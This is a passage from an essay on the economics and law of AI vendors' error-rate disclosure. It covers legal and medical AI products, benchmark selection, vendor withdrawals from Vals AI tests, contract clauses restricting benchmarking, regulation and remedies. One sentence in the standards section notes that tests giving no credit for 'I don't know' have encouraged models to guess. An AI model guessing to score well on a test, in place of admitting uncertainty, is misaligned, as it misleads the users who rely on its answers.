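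Guha and colleagues also describe a press release in which the vendor Paxton AI announced more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". The task was to recognise whether one case had explicitly overruled another, which simple programs can do almost perfectly by checking only which words appear. A vendor gains little by publishing an honest error rate of 3% if a rival with a worse tool can report 1% by choosing easier questions.

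Buyers may also fail to treat silence as bad news. In experiments that Jin, Luca and Martin published in 2021, people tended to guess that a number another player had chosen to hide was better than it was. If the lawyer always expects a 4% error rate from a silent vendor, the vendor with the 8% tool can charge $260 for something worth $220 to her. If she assumes that a silent vendor's tool makes no errors, perhaps because she remembers an advertisement for "hallucination-free" citations, even the vendor with the 1% tool loses $10 per seat by publishing its error rate. Guha and colleagues think relatively few legal buyers can assess such information critically, whereas hospitals have advanced IT departments.

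Finally, the vendor may not know its own error rate. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this protects sellers with something to hide, because buyers can't distinguish a bad result from a test that never took place. Suppose each vendor has a 50% chance of having tested its tool, and only the 1% and 3% vendors publish when they have a result. Those two are then silent half the time, and the 8% vendor is always silent. The error rate to expect from a silent vendor is

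(0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 1 × 8)/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 5%

The 8% vendor can therefore charge $250, $30 more than its tool is worth to the lawyer, even though she made no error in her reasoning.

Some of this ignorance is genuine because, as Guha and colleagues point out, client confidentiality can prevent a vendor from seeing how law firms use its product. But vendors often have enough material to test with. Spellbook sells software for drafting and reviewing contracts, and its *Terms of Service* (2026) allow it to keep customers' requests and the tool's replies for up to 90 days to look for quality problems. Legora, another legal AI company, has 5,161 test cases, each reviewed by a legal professional.

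### Motives that vendors have not stated

Vendors that know their error rate could also have reasons to hide it. The reasons below are inferences from vendors' incentives, since none of the companies discussed here has said that it holds them.

Sellers could reasonably fear that publishing an error rate would give competitors a number to use in their advertising. LexisNexis used the Stanford results this way in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which promoted its tool as accurate more than three times as often as Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI, a product that often could not answer. Lexis+ AI was accurate about 1.5 times as often as Westlaw's research tool. A vendor that publishes nothing is harder to attack in this way, at least until somebody else tests its product.

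A published error rate might also help a customer who sues. If a vendor knew that 3% of filing dates were wrong and still sold the tool for deadline work, a court could treat the figure as evidence of a known defect. Existing contracts reduce this risk considerably. LexisNexis' *General Terms and Conditions* (2026) exclude liability for errors and omissions and limit any other claim to at most a year's fees. At $300 a month, the limit is $3,600, while the lawyer's missed deadline costs $50,000.

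An error rate in a product's documentation could become a promise to customers. In Harvey's *Platform Agreement* (2026), the company warrants that its service will match its specifications, including those in its documentation, "in all material respects". If the documentation gave an error rate of 1% and a customer measured 3%, the customer might have a claim for breach of warranty. Harvey limits its liability to $250,000 or a year's fees, whichever is greater. Putting the rate in an advertisement is safer for the company, because customers agree that they have not relied on any statement outside the contract.

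The third possible motive is that publishing the true error rate could make the product look less useful. If a vendor reported that 1 filing date in 100 was wrong, a lawyer would know she had to check every date, which would take up much of the time the tool saves. But this motive is weaker where vendors already require checking. Thomson Reuters' *AI Usage Policy* (2026) bars customers from using AI output to help give professional advice unless a qualified professional has reviewed it.

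### Who left the Vals tests

It is easier to document what vendors do than why they do it. Vals AI compared legal AI products with lawyers in two studies. Both depended on vendors agreeing to take part, and several of the largest did not.

Vals AI initially evaluated Lexis+ AI for the first study, in February 2025, but LexisNexis withdrew the product from the sections in that report, according to Vals AI's *Industry Reports*. LexisNexis told the trade site Artificial Lawyer that the timing didn't work because it had just released a major upgrade, which in its view made the analysis "out-of-date and inaccurate" (*Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025).

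Other vendors complained that they had not heard about the study or had a chance to enter. Vals AI responded in May with a public invitation to take part in its next tests, as reported in LawNext's *Vals AI Issues Open Call for Vendors to Participate* (2025). The market leaders were still missing from the legal research study that October:

| Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
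| LexisNexis, February | Withdrew after an initial evaluation | Timing and a product upgrade |
| LexisNexis, October | Did not opt in | None |
| Thomson Reuters, October | Did not opt in | None |
| vLex, October | Agreed, then withdrew before publication | The test was not designed for enterprise tools |

The October reasons come from Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). According to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, Vals AI had signed up vendors for the legal research part of its first report, but they opted out once that part became a separate study.

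LexisNexis's explanation for its February withdrawal is plausible, because a score for an old version can mislead buyers. But nearly every test of a changing product has this problem, and the company could have entered the new version in October. vLex's explanation is harder to judge without knowing what an enterprise test would have involved. vLex said it was open to joining studies that suited it better. Neither withdrawal proves that a product did badly, and it is unclear whether either company had seen its scores.

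Even so, a test that allows late withdrawals can make a whole market look better than it is. If five products would score 60, 68, 74, 78 and 80, their average is 72. If the two weakest withdraw, the published average rises to 77, although no product has improved.

Choosing which tasks to enter has a similar effect. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that Thomson Reuters entered CoCounsel in four of the first study's seven tasks. CoCounsel's good results on those four don't show how it would have done on the other three.

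Some people in the industry expected buyers to think worse of companies that stayed out of testing. Legal IT Insider's *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* predicted that readers would take LexisNexis's withdrawal, "rightly or wrongly", as a damning sign about its results. Vaquill AI, a competitor, makes the same argument in its marketing, calling the refusal to be tested the strongest signal of 2026. By its own account, its product was not in the Vals or Stanford tests either. The economic argument predicts that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters would lose customers by staying out, but there is no good evidence that they did.

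### Contracts that limit testing

A customer who measures an error rate may not be allowed to share it. PointClickCare sells software, including an AI scribe built on Nabla's technology, to care homes and other health providers. In its *Addendum to MSA* (2026), customers agree not to "disclose to any third party the results of any benchmarking or performance testing". If a care home tested the scribe and found a false allergy in one note in 50, it apparently could not tell another care home.

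Lawyers call such terms DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the early 1980s made Oracle's database look slow. They are not always enforceable. In 2003 a New York court stopped the antivirus company Network Associates from using wording that restricted reviews and benchmark results, because the wording could mislead customers about their rights. The court did not outlaw DeWitt clauses in general.

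Spellbook forbids access "for competitive purposes", including "to benchmark against competitive offerings". The ban seems aimed at rival companies, but a law firm comparing Spellbook with another product before renewing its contract could reasonably worry about breaching it. Spellbook can suspend a customer's access as soon as it reasonably suspects a breach.

Thomson Reuters' *General Terms and Conditions* (2023) define the company's property to include "performance information" derived from a customer's use of its services, and bar customers from publishing that property without permission. Read literally, these terms could stop a law firm from publishing its own count of the errors it found in CoCounsel. The clause may have been written for ordinary usage statistics, and a court might read it more narrowly, but a cautious firm would probably ask before publishing.

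Other vendors limit how customers can run a test rather than what they can publish:

| Company and date of terms | Restriction relevant to testing | Limit on most damages |
|---|---|---|
| PointClickCare, March 2026 | No disclosure of test results | – |
| Spellbook, March 2026 | No benchmarking for competitive purposes | One year's fees |
| Thomson Reuters, November 2023 | No publishing of its property, including performance information | One year's fees |
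| LexisNexis, June 2026 | No automated access or outside AI agents without written permission | Direct damages or one year's fees, whichever is less |
| Harvey, January 2026 | No automated scraping of output | One year's fees or $250,000, whichever is more |

A vendor's ban on automated access makes a test slower but rarely impossible. If it takes two minutes to paste in a question and save the answer, 2,250 questions take 75 hours. Checking the answers takes much longer, with or without the ban.

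Researchers may be unable to access a product at all. OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, is meant for health professionals, and its *Network Terms of Use* (2025) prohibit automated searches. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes a medical librarian who could not assess the product because she had no National Provider Identifier, the number US health professionals use for billing. Medical librarians are trained to evaluate sources, so this requirement excludes some of the people best placed to find errors.

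Removing these restrictions would not make all the missing figures public. Guha and colleagues argue that law firms have their own reason to keep test results secret, because a firm that knows which tool works best has an advantage over competitors. Many firms may be running good tests whose results neither vendors nor other lawyers see.

### What sellers do publish

Sellers do disclose some results. OpenAI has published hallucination rates in several system cards, and in May 2025 it opened a web page for safety results that it promised to update between releases. OpenAI said the page shares "a subset" of its results. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) notes that the company both runs the tests and decides what to share. The changes to GPT-6 Astra's published rate within a day or so show how much can depend on those decisions.

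Some legal vendors also publish tests. Harvey released a hallucination benchmark in 2024, and LLRX calls the company "remarkably transparent" about its hallucination rate. Legora has published results on a selection from its 5,161 cases covering 28 practice areas. It tests its whole product, including the legal sources and tools, so its results reflect what a lawyer uses much more closely than a test of the underlying model would. But Legora's own engineers and partner law firms wrote the cases, so a competitor could not easily get a score to compare with Legora's.

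Companies tend to promote the results that suit them. In a press release, OpenEvidence promoted a finding from Wu and colleagues' randomised study that physicians who could choose any AI tool picked its product more often than all other outside chatbots combined. In the same release, it advised readers to take the study's benchmarks "with a grain of salt" because they had not been peer reviewed. Popularity is useful to investors, but the benchmarks come much closer to measuring whether an answer might harm a patient.

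Nearly all vendors warn users that their tools make mistakes. Harvey tells customers that its output may contain errors or be incomplete, and Spellbook does not warrant that its output will be accurate or relevant. These warnings are honest, but they apply equally to every answer, so a lawyer can't use them to decide whether to check a filing date or a client's company history first.

Large customers can find out more. Harvey has separate *Evaluation Terms of Service* for organisations trying its product, and a firm with 500 lawyers could have each of them check five answers during a trial. If all 2,500 answers were correct, the firm could conclude that the error rate was probably below 1 in 750. A lawyer working alone could check far fewer answers and has less power to insist on an accuracy figure in the contract.

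Buyers also have to know what to ask for. Thomson Reuters, in its advice to law firms on choosing AI, recommends independent benchmarks, but the questions it highlights for vendors are about data security, data ownership, and the legal content and expertise behind the product. Firms should also ask how often the product is wrong, on what work, and who checked.

### Who must declare accuracy under the EU AI Act

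The European Union's AI Act contains the closest thing to a general duty to publish an error rate. Article 15 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to state each system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. The instructions go to the organisation that uses the system, and the provider does not have to publish them. The article sets no minimum accuracy and does not specify what to count, so one provider could report the share of correct claims and another the share of correct documents.

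The duty also misses most of the work discussed so far, because whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use:

| Intended use | High-risk? | Duty applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a judge research and interpret the law | Generally yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Helping a lawyer research a client's case | Generally no | – |
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness | Generally yes | December 2, 2027 |
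| Valuing a company's shares | Generally no | – |
| Prioritising emergency patients | Generally yes | December 2, 2027 |
| Diagnosis by a medical device that needs outside approval | Yes | August 2, 2028 |
| Transcribing a consultation | Generally no | – |

A judge who used a model to research the limitation period would therefore be entitled to an accuracy figure, but the lawyer arguing the case would not. The rules also make exceptions for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The duties that apply from 2027 to uses in the table were originally due in August 2026. The EU postponed them with the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

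The Act separately requires developers of general models such as GPT-6 Astra to document their models' capabilities and limitations for regulators and for companies that build on them. This documentation could help a legal vendor, but the requirement doesn't entitle the lawyer to an error rate for the product she uses.

### American rules on clinical software

The US health department came close to requiring accuracy figures for some clinical software. Its 2024 HTI-1 rule covered federally certified electronic health record systems. From January 2025, companies that supplied predictive tools as part of these systems had to give users information about each tool, including how it was developed and how well it performed in tests.

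The rule did not require the company to supply information about a tool that a hospital had bought from somebody else, and it let the company mark some items, such as results on outside data, as unavailable. In December 2025 the department proposed removing the requirement as part of HTI-5, a package of cuts to its certification rules.

A 2016 law exempts some software that advises clinicians from Food and Drug Administration regulation as a medical device if the clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption encourages vendors to show their sources. A doctor can use those sources to check a dose, but not to find out how often the software gets doses wrong.

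### Penalties for false figures

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act when a company advertises accuracy that it can't support. In April 2025 it accused Workado of claiming that its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate, when independent testing had found it only 53% accurate on general content, barely better than chance. The company had to stop making such claims without reliable evidence and keep the evidence for any new ones.

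The FTC also acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the product's answers matched a human lawyer's. In the final order from early 2025, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and tell past subscribers about the product's limits. Texas applied similar reasoning under state law in its settlement with Pieces over the company's advertised hallucination rate.

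The FTC is now conducting a larger inquiry. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The inquiry might uncover internal error rates, but they aren't its reported focus, and the FTC doesn't normally publish companies' documents during an investigation.

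Most of these actions punish a false or unsupported figure but leave a company free to publish none. Pieces, for example, agreed to explain any hallucination rate it advertised, but it did not have to advertise one. This supports one part of Grossman and Milgrom's argument, since buyers can trust a published rate more if companies are punished for lying. But it also makes publishing no rate relatively safer. A vendor that advertises "1% error" needs evidence for that number, but a regulator has much less to test if a competitor only promises "trustworthy answers". The FTC can also pursue misleading omissions, but it would be much harder to show that leaving out an error rate had deceived anyone.

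### Standard definitions

The cheapest proposal is a common standard for what vendors count. For a tool that writes legal memos, the standard could require vendors to report the share of memos with at least one serious error, the number of memos checked, the kind of work, the product version and settings, and the graders' error rates. A lawyer could then compare one vendor's 3% error rate with another's 1%, provided both had used similar questions.

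The Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, has begun to do this for medicine. Its *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* includes a measure of how often clinicians prefer an AI summary to a human one, with a warning not to treat that preference as a measure of correctness or safety. The warning is useful because a vendor could easily advertise the preference as accuracy.

The main drawbacks of a standard are the time needed to agree on one and the risk of choosing a bad one. If a standard counted only false statements, vendors could improve their scores by making the tool say less, and more memos might leave out the written acknowledgement of the debt. Tests that give no credit for "I don't know" have already encouraged models to guess. A standard also can't stop vendors from choosing easy questions unless someone else supplies the questions.

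### Outside testing

An independent organisation could supply the questions and keep them secret. Guha and colleagues propose three ways to do this, each needing roughly a tenth as many resources as the one before. In the most expensive, a public body or foundation would run regular tests itself, as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology has done for face recognition since 1994. Vendors submit their systems and the institute tests them on private data, so vendors can't practise on the questions. With less money, law firms, vendors and academics could form a consortium. With very little, a funder could give grants for small tests, preferably of tools used by people who can't afford a lawyer.

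The researchers don't price these options, so the figures here are rough estimates. Checking 1,800 filing dates from each of ten products at $60 per date would cost about $1.1 million. Split among 100,000 lawyers, that is about $11 each, far less than they would spend repeating the test separately. Checking whole memos would cost much more. At three and a half hours per memo, checking 1,800 from each of the ten products would take 63,000 hours, or about 30 lawyers working full-time for a year. Checking 200 memos per product would take 7,000 hours in total, but would measure a 5% error rate only to within about three percentage points.

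Who pays for the testing also matters. Vendors may choose lenient testers. Law firms will want tests of the work that large firms do, and may want to keep the results private for a while so that competitors don't benefit for free. A government would have more reason to publish everything, but Guha and colleagues doubt that most American state regulators have the expertise. A federal body might also struggle to write good questions about the limitation periods of 50 states.

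Public testing seems the best of these options for legal research, because many lawyers ask similar questions and any of them could use the results. It is less useful for a hospital's own records or a firm's private contracts, where the error rate depends heavily on the particular documents.

### Compulsory disclosure

A government could require vendors to publish any error rate they know. This would be easy to enforce in theory, but it might reduce testing. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that a seller who must disclose every result can have a reason not to run the test, because buyers then can't treat a lack of results as a bad sign. The vendor whose tool has an 8% error rate would do better not to test it and let the lawyer assume 4%.

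A rule would therefore have to require a test as well as disclosure. The test would cost a start-up with 50 customers as much as a company with 50,000, making it harder for small companies to compete. Limiting the duty to products above a certain size would help, but small vendors can also make dangerous tools.

### Pooled incident reports

Professionals could report AI errors to a shared database. NASA has run a confidential system for reporting safety problems in American aviation since 1976, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report in time. Without similar protection, a lawyer who reported that a tool had given her the wrong filing date might give her client evidence for a negligence claim against her.

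Reports from users can reveal errors that no tester thought to look for. If six lawyers in one state reported the same outdated limitation period, the vendor could correct it and warn everyone else who had received it. At 20 minutes each, 10,000 reports would take about 3,300 hours of professional time, and staff would then have to read them and remove confidential details.

Vendors know how many requests their products answer, so they could supply the total needed to turn incident counts into error rates. But users would still report only the errors they noticed, so the database would be much better for finding particular faults than for comparing products.

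### Insurance

An insurer that covers AI errors has a direct reason to estimate how often they happen. In 2025, insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering cover through the start-up Armilla for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

Suppose the lawyer relies on 200 AI-generated filing dates a year, catches 90% of the wrong ones and loses $50,000 on each one she misses. With an error rate of *p*, her expected annual loss is

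200 × *p* × 0.1 × $50,000 = $1,000,000 × *p*

The expected loss is $500 if 1 date in 2,000 is wrong and $10,000 if 1 in 100 is wrong. An insurer that doesn't know the error rate has to charge more in case it is high, exclude AI errors from the policy, or test the tool first. A vendor with an accurate tool could gain by cooperating with the test, because its customers would pay lower premiums.

The cost of insurance is the premium, which has to cover the insurer's testing, administration and profit as well as claims. Insurance can also make people less careful, so the insurer would probably require lawyers to keep checking the model's output and might refuse to pay if they had not. An insurer that had measured error rates well would have little reason to publish them, because it could use them to set better prices than its competitors.
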